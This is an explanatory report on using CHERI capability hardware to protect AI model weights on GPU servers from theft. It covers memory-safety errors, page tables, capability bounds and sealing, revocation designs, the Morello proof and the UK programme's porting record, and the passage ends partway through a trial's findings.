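# CHERI capability hardware as a long-term basis for secure machine learning hosts

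## GPU servers, model weights and memory errors

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) extends processor instruction sets so that the hardware checks every pointer a program uses. It replaces ordinary pointers, which hold only a memory address, with capabilities, which also carry limits on what memory they can reach. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International designed CHERI to stop an old kind of programming mistake, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. This matters for AI because the servers that run AI models depend on millions of lines of code prone to that mistake.

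A thief would want to take the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from such a server. The American policy research institute RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough computing power to run the model and a knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND also thought weights easier to guard than a company's other secrets, because an engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of weights, and few people need to read the full weights freely for their work.

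### From storage to GPU memory

A GPU server is more or less two computers in one box. The host is a conventional computer with processors (CPUs), main memory, disks, network cards and an operating system, nearly always Linux. The other is a set of GPUs (graphics processing units), which do the arithmetic of AI and each have their own fast memory. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked on a recent NVIDIA design with two CPUs and four GPUs in each server. Their larger test model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights in an 805 GB file, and each GPU has to receive 217 GB.

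The weights usually pass through host memory on their way to the GPU. When a program requests the weights file, Linux reads it from a disk or over the network into the page cache, a part of main memory where it keeps recently used file data. The program then copies the weights to GPU memory, either directly from the page cache or through a staging buffer, a block of host memory used only for the transfer. *UMLoad* (2026) describes this path for llama.cpp, a common program for running models, and *InstantInfer* (2026) describes the same sequence for traditional loaders, which load the model's arrays of numbers one by one.

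So the weights stay in host memory for a time, unencrypted unless someone has taken special measures. They stay there longer than the hardware requires. Zhu and colleagues calculated that the CPU-GPU link could carry one GPU's share of the weights in about 1.2 seconds, but the existing loaders they tested took 45 to 67 seconds even when the file was already in main memory.

Copies also stay in host memory after they are used. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training cluster with 504 GPUs, found that some restarts read more data than had arrived over the network, because the page cache still held data from the previous session. To save the model, the cluster copied it from GPU memory to a staging area on each host, 20.55 GB per machine, and from there to network storage. The training program allocated this area once at the start and reused it for every save, so part of the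 most recently saved model probably stayed there between saves as well.

Once one server in a rack has loaded a model, its GPUs can send the weights directly to GPUs in other servers, mostly avoiding the host. Zhu and colleagues copied the weights to eight more servers this way in about a third of a second. Host software still has to arrange the transfer.

### The software that can reach the weights

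Six pieces of host software matter most. The table lists only their main languages, and nearly every large component also contains some code in others.

| Component | What it does | Main language | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Manages memory, files and all other programs | C, with a little Rust | All host memory, including the page cache |
| GPU kernel driver | Allocates GPU memory and controls access to it | C | Host memory, and GPU memory through the GPU |
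| CUDA-type runtime | Turns a program's requests into GPU work | C and C++ | Memory of the program that loads it |
| Inference server | Loads the model and answers users | Python, on top of C++ libraries | Its own copy of the weights, on host and GPU |
| Container system | Starts programs and keeps them apart | Go, with some C | Whatever the programs it starts can reach, and often more |
| Management controller | Powers, reflashes and monitors the server | C and C++ | Indirect: it can replace the firmware that starts the host |

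An inference server written in Python is less safe than it looks. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) reports about 280,000 lines of Python in vLLM, one of the most widely used inference servers. But the Python interpreter is a C program, and vLLM relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose core is C++. Python code that handles untrusted input may then pass it to C or C++ code, which has none of Python's checks.

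The GPU driver deserves the closest look because an attacker who controls it controls the host's main route to the GPU's memory. NVIDIA supplies the driver for Linux as several kernel modules and publishes the source of one version of them. The user-level CUDA libraries above the driver are proprietary. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), applications reach the GPU only through runtime and driver interfaces, while the kernel driver allocates memory, submits work and decides which program may access which part of GPU memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that the GPU System Processor, a small processor on the GPU that runs the firmware managing the chip, communicates on the host side only with the kernel driver. Some recent GPUs can block the driver from part of the GPU's memory if the operator enables the feature.

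### Spatial and temporal errors

Memory safety means that a program accesses only memory it is entitled to. Violations can be spatial or temporal. Wuyts, in *What are temporal and spatial memory safety?*, illustrates a spatial error with a program that tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten. Without a check, the program will read whatever is stored at that address. In a temporal error, the program uses an address that was once valid but no longer is. For example, a program might store a user's name, release the memory, and later try to print the name. If another part of the program has since stored a page count there, the user sees a number instead of his name.

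Python, Go and safe Rust prevent most memory errors through runtime checks, automatic memory management or, in Rust's case, mainly rules that the compiler enforces. C and C++ leave this to the programmer. A memory error usually causes a crash or a wrong number, but it becomes a security problem when an outsider can influence which address the program uses.

A case from May 2026 is an example of a spatial memory error in AI software. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running language models. The code that processed model files could read past the end of a buffer, so a stranger on the network could obtain data beyond it, including access keys and other users' conversations. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported that the flaw probably affected over 300,000 servers. Attackers would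 have little reason to steal weights this way, since people mostly use Ollama to run models that anyone can download. The faulty source files were written in Go, which normally checks bounds, but programmers can opt out of the check, and Go programs often call C libraries.

### Why one error in the kernel is enough

The Ollama flaw exposed only one program's memory. Programs are kept separate by page tables, which the kernel maintains. Each program uses its own set of memory addresses, and the processor looks up each one in the page table to find the physical address. Each entry in the table gives the physical location of one page of memory, usually 4 KB, and records whether the program may read or write to it. If an address has no valid entry, the processor blocks the access and passes control to the kernel.

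Page-based memory protection works well between programs but badly inside them. A 4 KB page has room for 64 objects of 64 bytes each, and the hardware will not stop a pointer meant for one of them from reaching the other 63. Engineers accept this because finer page tables would take up much more memory and give the processor far more entries to look up. An entry takes 8 bytes on today's server processors, so a table with one entry for every 4 KB adds about 0.2 per cent to the memory it describes. One entry for every 64 bytes would add 12.5 per cent.

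The table also does little to protect against mistakes in the kernel, because Linux normally maps nearly all physical memory into the kernel's address space. This is convenient for moving every process's data around, but it also means that a stray kernel pointer is likely to land on a page the kernel is allowed to read.

To reach the weights through such an error, an attacker first sends input to a privileged component through an ordinary channel, perhaps a network message or a request to the GPU driver. A flaw lets that input influence the address or length of a memory access. The processor allows the access because kernel code may touch the page. If the access is a read, the attacker can receive someone else's data. If it is a write, the attacker may be able to alter data that the kernel trusts and so gain the kernel's rights. Those rights give access to the page cache and the staging buffers,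 and also to GPU memory if the driver can read it.

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems, class this as the step from remote access to privileged software access, meaning control of the operating system or the firmware. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, say that a single error, perhaps one line among millions, can give an attacker total control of a system. Several of them built CHERI and have an interest in the point, but few security engineers would dispute it. An attacker needs only one usable error, even though many errors turn out to be useless.

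An attacker must still get the data out. Sending 805 GB at one gigabit per second takes a little under two hours, and RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for the defender, who has more chance to detect or stop the copying.

GPUs, disks and network cards read and write host memory directly, without going through the CPU's page tables. A separate unit, the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), translates the addresses that devices use and enforces permissions on them. *Active Access* (2019) explains that each page's entry contains one bit for reading and one for writing, and that the hardware blocks and logs any access the bits forbid. Like the CPU's page tables, the IOMMU works in whole pages. *IOTLB-SC* (2022) points out that a page accessible to a device may therefore also contain data that nobody meant to share with it.

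The same coarseness causes trouble when a program uses a device directly. *CAPIO* (Doku, Laughton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a harmless status register on the same page as a register that could open all of physical memory to the device. The kernel can grant access to the whole page or none of it. Smaller pages would not solve a further problem, which is that the IOMMU controls where a device writes but not what it writes. Lin and colleagues showed that a compromised GPU could put bad data where the driver expected good data, cause memory errors in the driver, and gain control of the Linux kernel with the IOMMU switched on.

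### The attacker, and the choice of remedy

How much of this matters depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on the theft of research ideas, kept the same five classes of attacker, with these rough sizes:

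| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; also insiders, with fewer resources but more access | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

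The last row, SL5, leads people to consider new processors. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 to work out how AI companies could reach that level, uses the same figures. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet do so, and its experts disagreed widely about what it would take. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker.

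RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, including bribery, burglary and tampering with equipment before delivery. CHERI does nothing about most of these and mainly helps against the exploitation of software flaws. RAND assumes that an SL5 attacker has a stock of flaws that no one else has discovered, and prompt patching does little against those. A host on which a memory error is useless to the attacker would help, whether or not the defender knows that the error exists.

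Supporters of capability hardware think AI companies should rebuild the host on processors that check every pointer, because this would protect existing C and C++ code, which nobody expects to rewrite in full. Others would keep conventional processors and remove memory errors through safer languages and mathematical proofs, using memory tagging, a more lightweight hardware check, to catch many of the errors that remain. A third group would stop trying to secure the host and would send the weights through it encrypted, so that only the GPU can decrypt them.

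## How CHERI capabilities work

A CHERI capability is 128 bits long, twice the length of an ordinary 64-bit pointer. Half of the bits hold the address, and the other half hold the limits on its use. The table gives the layout in a draft specification from RISC-V International (2024), which maintains the open RISC-V instruction set. Morello, Arm's experimental server-class CHERI processor, divides the 128 bits a little differently but works the same way.

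| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 | Where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds | 27 | The first address it may reach and the first address past the end, compressed |
| Permissions | 12 | Eight that the hardware enforces, such as read, write and execute, and four that software can define |
| Object type | 1 | Whether the capability is sealed (earlier CHERI designs have a longer field) |
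| Tag | 1, held separately | Whether the capability is valid |

The remaining bits are mostly spare. Two full addresses for the bounds would take 128 bits alone, and an early version of CHERI used 256 bits for each pointer. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024), who designed CHERI, say in *CHERI* that pointers four times the normal size are unworkable for the software they have in mind.

### The tag

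The tag stops an attacker from bypassing these limits by writing any 128 bits into memory and having the processor accept them as a capability. Every register that can hold a capability has a tag, and so does every aligned 16-byte block of memory. Tags have no addresses, so programs cannot write to them as they write to data, and the hardware moves each tag through the caches with its block. In main memory, a designer can put the tags in the spare bits of error-correcting memory or in a separate table, which takes up about 0.8 per cent of memory at one bit for every 128.

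No instruction turns an arbitrary number into a valid capability unless the program already holds a capability with at least the same rights. Losing a tag is much easier. The hardware clears it when a program:

- stores ordinary data over any byte of the 16-byte block;
- overwrites the address in a register with a plain integer;
- tries to widen the bounds or add a permission;
- tries to alter a sealed capability;
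- moves the address so far out of bounds that the compressed bounds would no longer decode correctly;
- loads the capability through another one that lacks permission to load tags.

In most of these cases the program keeps running, and an exception occurs only when it tries to use the untagged value as a pointer. If a flaw lets an attacker's network packet overwrite a stored pointer, the packet destroys the pointer without replacing it with one that works.

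### From the first capability to a driver's buffer

Two rules govern how software makes new capabilities. Provenance means that every valid capability derives from another valid one through a permitted operation. Monotonicity means that the new capability never has wider bounds or more permissions than its parent. At reset, the processor provides one or more root capabilities, which typically cover all of memory with every permission, and all other capabilities derive from them.

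In outline, the firmware on a server would start with the root capabilities and pass them, or narrower ones, to the kernel. The kernel would give each program capabilities to that program's own address space. Inside the program, the memory allocator would obtain a large region from the kernel, keep the capability to it, and derive a smaller one from it for each request. The same rules apply to code, because the register that holds the address of the next instruction is also a capability. This description assumes that every pointer is a capability. Programs can also mix capabilities with ordinary pointers, which gives much weaker protection.

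Suppose a GPU driver asks for a 4,096-byte buffer, and the kernel's allocator finds a free block at address 1,048,576. The allocator points its own capability, which covers the whole pool, at that address and executes an instruction that sets the length to 4,096. The resulting capability has a base of 1,048,576 and a top of 1,052,672, and the allocator returns it to the driver. The compiler and related tools arrange the bounds for local and global variables.

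The driver copies a user's request into the buffer in a loop that runs one step too long. Bytes 0 to 4,095 go in normally. The driver then moves the pointer to byte 4,096, which the processor allows because C programs often move a pointer past the end of an array and back again. For a buffer of this size, the address can stray at least 4,096 bytes on either side before the processor clears the tag. When the driver tries to write at byte 4,096, the address equals the top instead of being lower than it, so the processor raises an exception and the byte never reaches memory. An 8-byte write starting at byte 4,092 would also fail, since the processor checks every byte. A conventional processor would carry out both writes. The buffer fills exactly one page, but the kernel is usually allowed to write to the next page too, so the page table would not stop either write.

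The exception still leaves the kernel with a faulty driver. Unless the kernel has recovery code, the machine may well crash, which is still a problem but better than a hijacked kernel.

### Bounds for gigabytes of weights

The bounds fit in 27 bits because their precision falls as the buffer grows, much as in floating-point numbers. They are exact to the byte for buffers shorter than 4,096 bytes. For a longer buffer, whose length is at least 2^*m* but less than 2^(*m*+1), the specification's exponent is *E* = *m* − 12. The format also uses the lowest three bits of each stored bound to hold the exponent, so the base and the top must both be multiples of 2^(*E*+3), which equals 2^(*m*−9).

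Applied to the buffers on a GPU host, including some from the systems described earlier, the formula gives these alignments:

| Buffer | *m* | Base and top must be multiples of |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's 4,096-byte buffer | 12 | 8 bytes |
| A 4 GiB array | 32 | 8 MiB |
| A 20.55 GB staging area for saving a model | 34 | 32 MiB |
| One GPU's 217 GB share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37 | 256 MiB |
| The whole 805 GB file | 39 | 1 GiB |

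The required alignment is never more than 1/512 of the buffer's length, so rounding up the length wastes at most 0.2 per cent. The 217 GB share would need about 160 MB of padding. The bounds refer to virtual addresses, the ones that programs use, so an ordinary program's padding can be a range of addresses with no physical memory behind it. When the kernel reaches a buffer through its map of all physical memory, neighbouring addresses are neighbouring memory, so the padding there takes up physical memory.

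When a capability cannot express the requested bounds exactly, one RISC-V instruction clears its tag and another rounds the bounds outward. An allocator that uses the rounding instruction must keep other objects out of the padding, because the weight pointer can reach anything placed there. Similarly, in a weights file that packs its arrays closely together, a pointer to one large array may also cover the edges of its neighbours, but this matters little because the neighbours are also weights.

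### Sealing, and doors into compartments

A compartment is a part of a program or kernel that can reach only the memory and entry points for which it holds capabilities. Bounds and permissions are enough to isolate the compartment, but other code must still be able to call it. When it runs, the compartment must gain access to its private data without the caller ever having that access.

CHERI uses sealing to let a program call into a compartment without gaining access to its data. A sealed capability carries a type number in its object type field, and its holder can copy it and pass it on but cannot read memory through it or change it. *PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in version 9 of the CHERI instruction set. For example, a compartment might hold the key for decrypting model weights. The trusted code that sets up the compartment makes a code capability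 for its entry function and a data capability for its key, seals both with the same type number, and gives the pair to the rest of the program. A caller can use them only through an instruction named CInvoke, which checks that the types match, unseals both capabilities and jumps to the entry function in one indivisible step. The caller cannot jump past a check at the start of the function, because it cannot alter the address, and it cannot combine the code with another compartment's data, because the types would differ.

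The RISC-V draft has a simpler form of sealing called a sentry, or sealed entry, which is a sealed code pointer that the ordinary jump instruction unseals as it jumps. The draft leaves general sealing, with many types, to an extension outside its version 1.0. A small piece of trusted code can manage the switch between compartments, record who called whom, and stop capabilities from leaking across, but an error in that code could undo the separation. Sealing also doesn't restrict what callers can request. If the compartment will decrypt weights for any caller, an attacker who controls a caller can request them.

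### What has been proved about Morello

CHERI's protection fails if even one instruction lets a program obtain a capability it should not have, and Arm's architecture has a great many instructions. Researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International therefore wrote a machine-checked proof for Morello, which they describe on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers. They proved a property called reachable capability monotonicity, which roughly means that no code, even malicious code, can increase the set of capabilities available to it during normal execution. The guarantee holds until control passes to another domain through an exception or a sealed capability.

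The team broke the theorem into two statements about single instructions. Every capability that an instruction writes to a register must derive legally from the instruction's inputs, and every memory access must be authorized by a capability with the right bounds and permissions. They proved both for every instruction, and the theorem follows. The formal description of Morello was 210,000 lines long. The main proof took two people about 24 person-months, after a similar amount of preparation, and uncovered three design mistakes that would have broken the property. Arm fixed them before making the chip.

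The proof covers the instruction set as written and leaves out several things that matter on a GPU host:

- The chip itself. Arm's circuits could contain errors that the specification does not.
- Side channels, such as timing and power use, which the specification does not describe.
- Several cores running at once. The team expects this to make little difference.
- Address translation. The proof assumes a fixed page table, so the kernel code that edits page tables remains trusted. A capability to a virtual address is only as good as the mapping behind it.
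- External debuggers and some privileged instructions that create capabilities. The proof assumes that both are off.

The model also does not include a GPU that writes to host memory on its own. Monotonicity does not establish whether a particular compartment keeps its secrets, because that depends on how software uses the instructions. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) addresses this question with a proof about the secure encapsulation of software components on Morello.

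### Memory that a program has freed

When a program frees a buffer, every copy of the buffer's capability keeps its bounds and tag, and the allocator may soon reuse the memory for another allocation. Older capability machines often handled this problem by sending each access through a central table, where one change could cancel every copy. CHERI's designers avoided such a table for speed, so software has to find the stale copies and clear their tags one by one, a process called revocation.

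Tags make the search reliable, because software can tell a capability from a number that merely looks like an address. Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cornucopia Reloaded*, built the current standard version for CheriBSD, a CHERI adaptation of the FreeBSD operating system. It works as follows:

1. When a program frees memory, the allocator puts it in quarantine instead of reusing it, and marks it in a bitmap that has one bit for every 16 bytes.
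2. Once the quarantine exceeds a quarter of the heap, the kernel starts a sweep. It first stops the program briefly to check the registers and any pointers that the kernel holds on the program's behalf.
3. The kernel then looks at every page that may contain capabilities. If the base of a capability falls in quarantined memory, the kernel clears its tag. It tests the base because a pointer's address may stray outside its object while the base cannot.
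4. After a complete sweep, the allocator can reuse the memory that was in quarantine when the sweep began.

Pages of model weights contain no capabilities, so a revocation sweep should not need to read them. The overhead of sweeping depends mostly on how fast a program frees memory and how many pointers it keeps.

An earlier version, Cornucopia, stopped the program at the end of the sweep to check the registers and recheck every page to which the program had written capabilities during the sweep. On Morello, the median pauses were up to 30 milliseconds. Reloaded avoids these pauses with a load barrier. Each page-table entry has a bit that the processor compares with a bit of its own. At the start of a sweep, the kernel flips the processor's bit, so the first attempt to load a capability from any page not yet swept causes an exception. The kernel then cleans that page, updates its entry and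 lets the program continue. The program can therefore never load a pointer to memory that was already in quarantine when the sweep began.

The remaining overhead varies by program. Filardo and colleagues ran eight programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of processor tests, on Morello, with the sweeps on a second core. Two never triggered a sweep. The two that slowed most, xalancbmk and omnetpp, allocate memory constantly. They ran 29.4 and 23.1 per cent slower, and their memory traffic rose by 60 and 45 per cent. These figures exclude any general overhead from capabilities, because the baseline already used them everywhere. The researchers noted that a newer version of xalancbmk ran at about half speed with one common conventional allocator compared with another, so programmers already live with differences of this size.

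Reloaded stops use after reallocation, where a stale pointer reaches data that now belongs to someone else. A stale pointer can still read or write its old object while that object is in quarantine. Filardo and colleagues consider this tolerable because attackers usually want the old pointer to overlap with something new. The argument also holds fairly well for weight theft, since the pointer reaches only an object that its holder could already reach. Uninitialized memory is a harder problem for weights. If an allocator reuses an old staging buffer without erasing it, the new owner can read the leftover data without exceeding its capability's bounds. CHERI's designers assume that allocators will keep zeroing memory to prevent this.

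### Three newer designs

Three designs from 2026 change the hardware so that pointers to a block of memory stop working as soon as the program frees it. All three run on FPGAs, programmable chips that researchers use for prototypes, and none exists in a production processor.

PICASSO brings back a limited central table. Each heap capability carries a number, which Gülmez and colleagues call a color, and the table records whether that color is still valid. Freeing an object changes its entry, which disables every copy of the pointer at once, so the allocator can reuse the memory immediately. The system sweeps memory only to recycle colors. The team measured an average slowdown of about 5 per cent on SPEC and 3 to 8 per cent on two databases and a network service. The main weakness is the limited number of colors, which restricts a program to about 2.09 million live objects.

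*CHERI-D* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026), developed at Cambridge, keeps the record beside the object instead. An 8-bit number sits just outside the bounds that the program can reach, and the capability carries a matching number. The processor compares the two on each access. Freeing the object changes the stored number, and the allocator can reuse the memory 254 times before it needs quarantine and a sweep. On the omnetpp benchmark, this cut the number of sweeps from 2,792 to 12. But the prototype has a single core, and it covers only objects that fit in a 4 KiB page, so a buffer of model weights would still depend on ordinary sweeps.

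In another approach from the same group, *PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) fills freed memory with special capabilities that block access to the place where they are stored. Reads through a stale pointer cause an exception, and the hardware silently discards writes. Optionally, the hardware can also catch programs that read new memory before writing to it, although some existing CheriBSD software fails under that rule. PoisonCap still needs quarantine and sweeps. It adds 1.1 per cent to the processor's logic and 2.2 per cent to its registers, and it runs no slower than Reloaded when Reloaded also zeroes memory.

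PoisonCap's main advantage is that it can work with allocators inside other allocators. Many large programs, including the standard Python interpreter that runs most AI software, take large blocks of memory from the system and divide them up themselves. Reloaded has one bitmap, normally for the system allocator, and does not detect when such a program frees a piece of its own block. PoisonCap records the bounds of the freed piece, so it can block pointers to that piece while the inner allocator's wider pointer still works. The team demonstrated this with an allocator in the SQLite database.

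Wang and colleagues compared three of the four designs on the same FPGA processor, using SPEC:

| Design | When a stale pointer fails | Average slowdown | Extra memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornucopia Reloaded | After the next sweep | 13.3% | 176% |
| PICASSO | On freeing | 5.8% | 36.5% |
| CHERI-D | On freeing | 1.6% | 11.1% |

The test puts Reloaded at a disadvantage because the program and the sweeps shared one core. Omnetpp ran 105 per cent slower in this test, compared with 23 per cent slower on Morello with a spare core. The ranking also depends on the program. On SQLite, which mostly allocates large blocks, CHERI-D was hardly faster than Reloaded. Because these designs add new fields and checks, the Morello proof does not cover them, and the CHERI-D paper recommends a new one.

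### Which systems have temporal safety

Some texts say that CHERI offers no temporal safety, and of the basic instruction set this is true. Whether a real system has it depends on the software and, in some cases, on extra hardware:

- CheriBSD's *Heap temporal memory safety* says that release 23.11 includes it for the heaps of user programs, with load barriers. This is the Reloaded design, which runs on Morello and on CHERI versions of RISC-V.
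- CHERIoT, a CHERI design for microcontrollers, checks each capability against a bitmap as the program loads it. This is practical because all the memory is on the chip, and much harder with a server's large external memory.
- A program that uses capabilities without revocation has spatial safety only.

None of the server-class designs described here protects the kernel heap or the stack against use-after-free errors. A GPU driver in the kernel keeps its objects on the kernel heap, so on these systems capabilities would catch the driver's overflow at byte 4,096 but not its use of a buffer it had already freed.

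## The case for capability hardware, Morello and the UK programme

Even with such gaps, CHERI's designers think capability hardware may be the fastest way to make existing software memory safe, because so much of it is written in C and C++. In a November 2024 talk, Watson and colleagues counted about 13 billion lines of C and C++ in open-source projects, compared with about 40 million lines of Rust. They propose to keep the C and C++ code and recompile it for a modified processor.

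Robert Watson, Simon Moore and Peter Sewell lead the CHERI research at Cambridge. David Chisnall, another of CHERI's designers, co-founded SCI Semiconductor, which makes CHERI processors, so he has a commercial interest in CHERI's adoption.

### Recompiling instead of rewriting

Chisnall's *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI* describes an early experiment with tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic. The team first used capabilities only for the buffer that holds each packet and split the code that handled it into compartments, which meant changing 1,700 lines. When they later made every pointer a capability, they changed four lines. Some of the difference may come from the compartments, but Chisnall attributes most of it to having only one kind of pointer. A programmer who mixes two kinds has to keep track of which is which, while a compiler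 can convert all of them automatically.

Most of the remaining changes are in code that makes assumptions about pointers, such as that each one is 8 bytes long. Watson and colleagues compare the work to the move from 32-bit to 64-bit processors. Chisnall estimates, without giving a breakdown, that rewriting about 100 million lines in a memory-safe language would cost at least tens of billions of dollars, or hundreds of dollars a line.

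Watson and colleagues also pointed out that in the previous year they had adapted more lines of code to memory safety than there were in all open-source Rust. The comparison overstates CHERI's achievement, because Rust's compiler rejects most memory errors before a program runs, whereas a recompiled C program still contains its errors and stops when it reaches one.

### Protection without secrets

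Most operating systems make memory errors harder to exploit by placing code and data at random addresses. An attacker who learns one address through some other flaw can often work out the rest, and may be able to keep guessing even without one. According to Watson and colleagues, attackers have typically found a way around each new defence of this type within a couple of years.

A capability check doesn't rely on a secret that an attacker could leak or guess. It tests whether an access is within bounds, so an attack that fails once will fail however often it is repeated. This is probably the advocates' best argument for AI companies worried about SL5 attackers, who have years to collect leaked addresses and the staff to combine several flaws. It applies only to errors that the bounds cover. If software gives a pointer bounds that are too wide, the hardware will allow accesses that it should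 block.

### Compartments for the other bugs

Memory safety does nothing about a forgotten permission check or a deliberately sabotaged library. CHERI's advocates rely on compartments for these. Chisnall says memory safety deals with about 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities and compartments could raise this to 80 or 90 per cent, or close to 100. The higher figures are his expectation, not a measurement.

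Compartments were the project's original goal. Browser developers wanted to decode every image in its own sandbox, which could mean tens of thousands of sandboxes, but Chisnall says separate processes work well only up to a few tens. In his view, isolating two pieces of software is easy until they need to share data. Conventional processes must either copy data through the kernel or share whole pages. He cites a macOS framework that copies each message seven times.

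With capabilities, one compartment can pass another a pointer to a single object. It can also remove a permission from that pointer so that the receiver can follow every link in a data structure but change nothing. Based partly on early FPGA benchmarks, Watson and colleagues expect the overhead of creating and switching between compartments to be at least ten times lower than for processes.

On a GPU host, the code that reads users' requests could run in a compartment with no capability to the weights. An attacker who took control of that code would need a second flaw to reach the weights. Chisnall puts the extra code needed to defend such boundaries at 1 to 3 per cent. Much of his evidence comes from CHERIoT, which has a small operating system designed around compartments from the start. Dividing up an inference server that wasn't designed that way may well take more code.

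### From DARPA to Morello

CHERI began in 2010 with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The team ran its early designs on FPGAs, including one built into a tablet computer in 2013, and began working with Arm in 2014. No production chips followed. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, attributes this to a deadlock. Chip makers will not build hardware that has no software, programmers will not write software for hardware that does not exist, and customers do not ask for either because few know about the problem.

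The British government tried to break the deadlock with Digital Security by Design, a programme announced in 2019 that ended in 2025. The government put in £70 million and expected at least £117 million from industry. More than half of the public money, £37.5 million, went to an Arm-led project to build Morello. The rest paid for academic research, software, industry trials, and loans of boards to companies.

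Arm based Morello on its Neoverse N1 server core, producing a four-core, 2.5 GHz chip with capabilities throughout. Arm made roughly a thousand chips, and the boards shipped in 2022. Morello showed that capabilities can work in a fast, modern processor and gave researchers something much quicker than an FPGA. Because it was designed as a prototype, its speed is hard to interpret.

RSM compared the programme's results with its targets:

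| Measure | Target | Result by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private co-investment | £117 million | £238 million |
| Money from other parts of government | £6 million | £30 million |
| New jobs | 100 | 405 |
| Companies that rated the board positively | 200 | Missed; 51 companies joined the loan scheme |
| Private research spending on products | £800 million by 2027 | Within reach only if a commercial chip appears |

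The £238 million is weaker evidence of market demand than it seems. About £102 million was extra spending on the funded projects, mostly by Arm on Morello, and nearly £132 million was related research by large companies such as Google and Microsoft. None of it came from sales of CHERI products, because there were none on the market when RSM finished its work.

The programme also failed to reach the market as planned. The plan was for Arm to put CHERI into a standard processor design and for at least one of the big mobile operating systems to adopt it. UKRI's evaluators concluded that this was unlikely in the medium term. They cited the amount of code to update, the other work that chip designers would have to give up, and competition for space on the chip from features that customers had asked for. Arm told the evaluators that it was still interested and was designing its own compartment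 technology to be compatible with CHERI's.

The programme had more commercial success with microcontrollers, after Microsoft published CHERIoT in 2022 and the programme funded test boards based on it. This could benefit the small chips on a server board. But a GPU host also needs a large, fast main processor, and the programme did not get a CHERI processor of that kind into production.

### The porting record

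The advocates' strongest evidence is the software they have ported to CHERI. In 2021, Capabilities Limited, a company led by Watson and Google's Ben Laurie, spent three months adapting parts of a desktop system, including the KDE desktop and the Qt library. The team changed about 1,600 of roughly 6 million lines of code, or 0.026 per cent (Capabilities Limited, 2021). They did only limited testing of the running programs.

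By May 2024 the Morello desktop had grown to more than 100 million lines of memory-safe C and C++. CheriBSD offered about 10,000 third-party packages in memory-safe form, including the nginx web server and the PostgreSQL database. Its kernel included Panfrost, an open-source driver for Arm's graphics processors, so at least one GPU driver can work with capabilities. The Chromium browser and OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, still ran as ordinary Arm programs beside the protected ones. Advocates see this mix as an advantage because a company can move one program at a time.

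Other projects changed more. UKRI's *Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes* (2025) reports changes ranging from less than 0.1 per cent of lines to 1 or 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, a million-line driver would need changes to 10,000 lines, which is a serious project but much less work than a rewrite.

### The defence trial

Most of these figures come from the people who know CHERI best. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, wanted to know how others would manage. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) reports on 15 teams from industry and universities that each received a Morello board and funding for up to 12 months. Each team ported software of its own choice that was relevant to defence, including a smart camera, drone libraries, a web stack, an operating system kernel and the Python interpreter. Only one team had wide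 experience of CHERI, although six had used Morello in the earlier loan scheme. Eleven teams worked on CheriBSD, three ran their code directly on the hardware, and one used Linux.

Faily judged the projects too different to compare numerically. He analysed each team's final report using grounded theory, a method in which the researcher labels passages of text and builds themes from the labels instead of testing a hypothesis. He ended up with 88 labels attached to 321 quotations, and found no new themes after the twelfth report. The method shows what kinds of problem occurred but not how common each was. One person did the labelling, and commercial restrictions prevented Faily from publishing the teams' own words.

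He found six types of blocker:

| Blocker | What teams ran into |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | Packages that nobody had ported, and a development tool that kept crashing |
| Scarce knowledge | Outdated or scattered instructions, few realistic examples, and little help with compartments |
| Missing tools | No familiar code editors on CheriBSD, and a debugger that could not match crashes inside compartments to source code |
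| Technical debt | Code and build tools that made assumptions about the size of pointers |
| Performance | Slower machine-learning inference, and at times 35 per cent less throughput in a networking framework |
| Unstable platform | Processor resets, unpredictable start-up times, and drivers that crashed the kernel |

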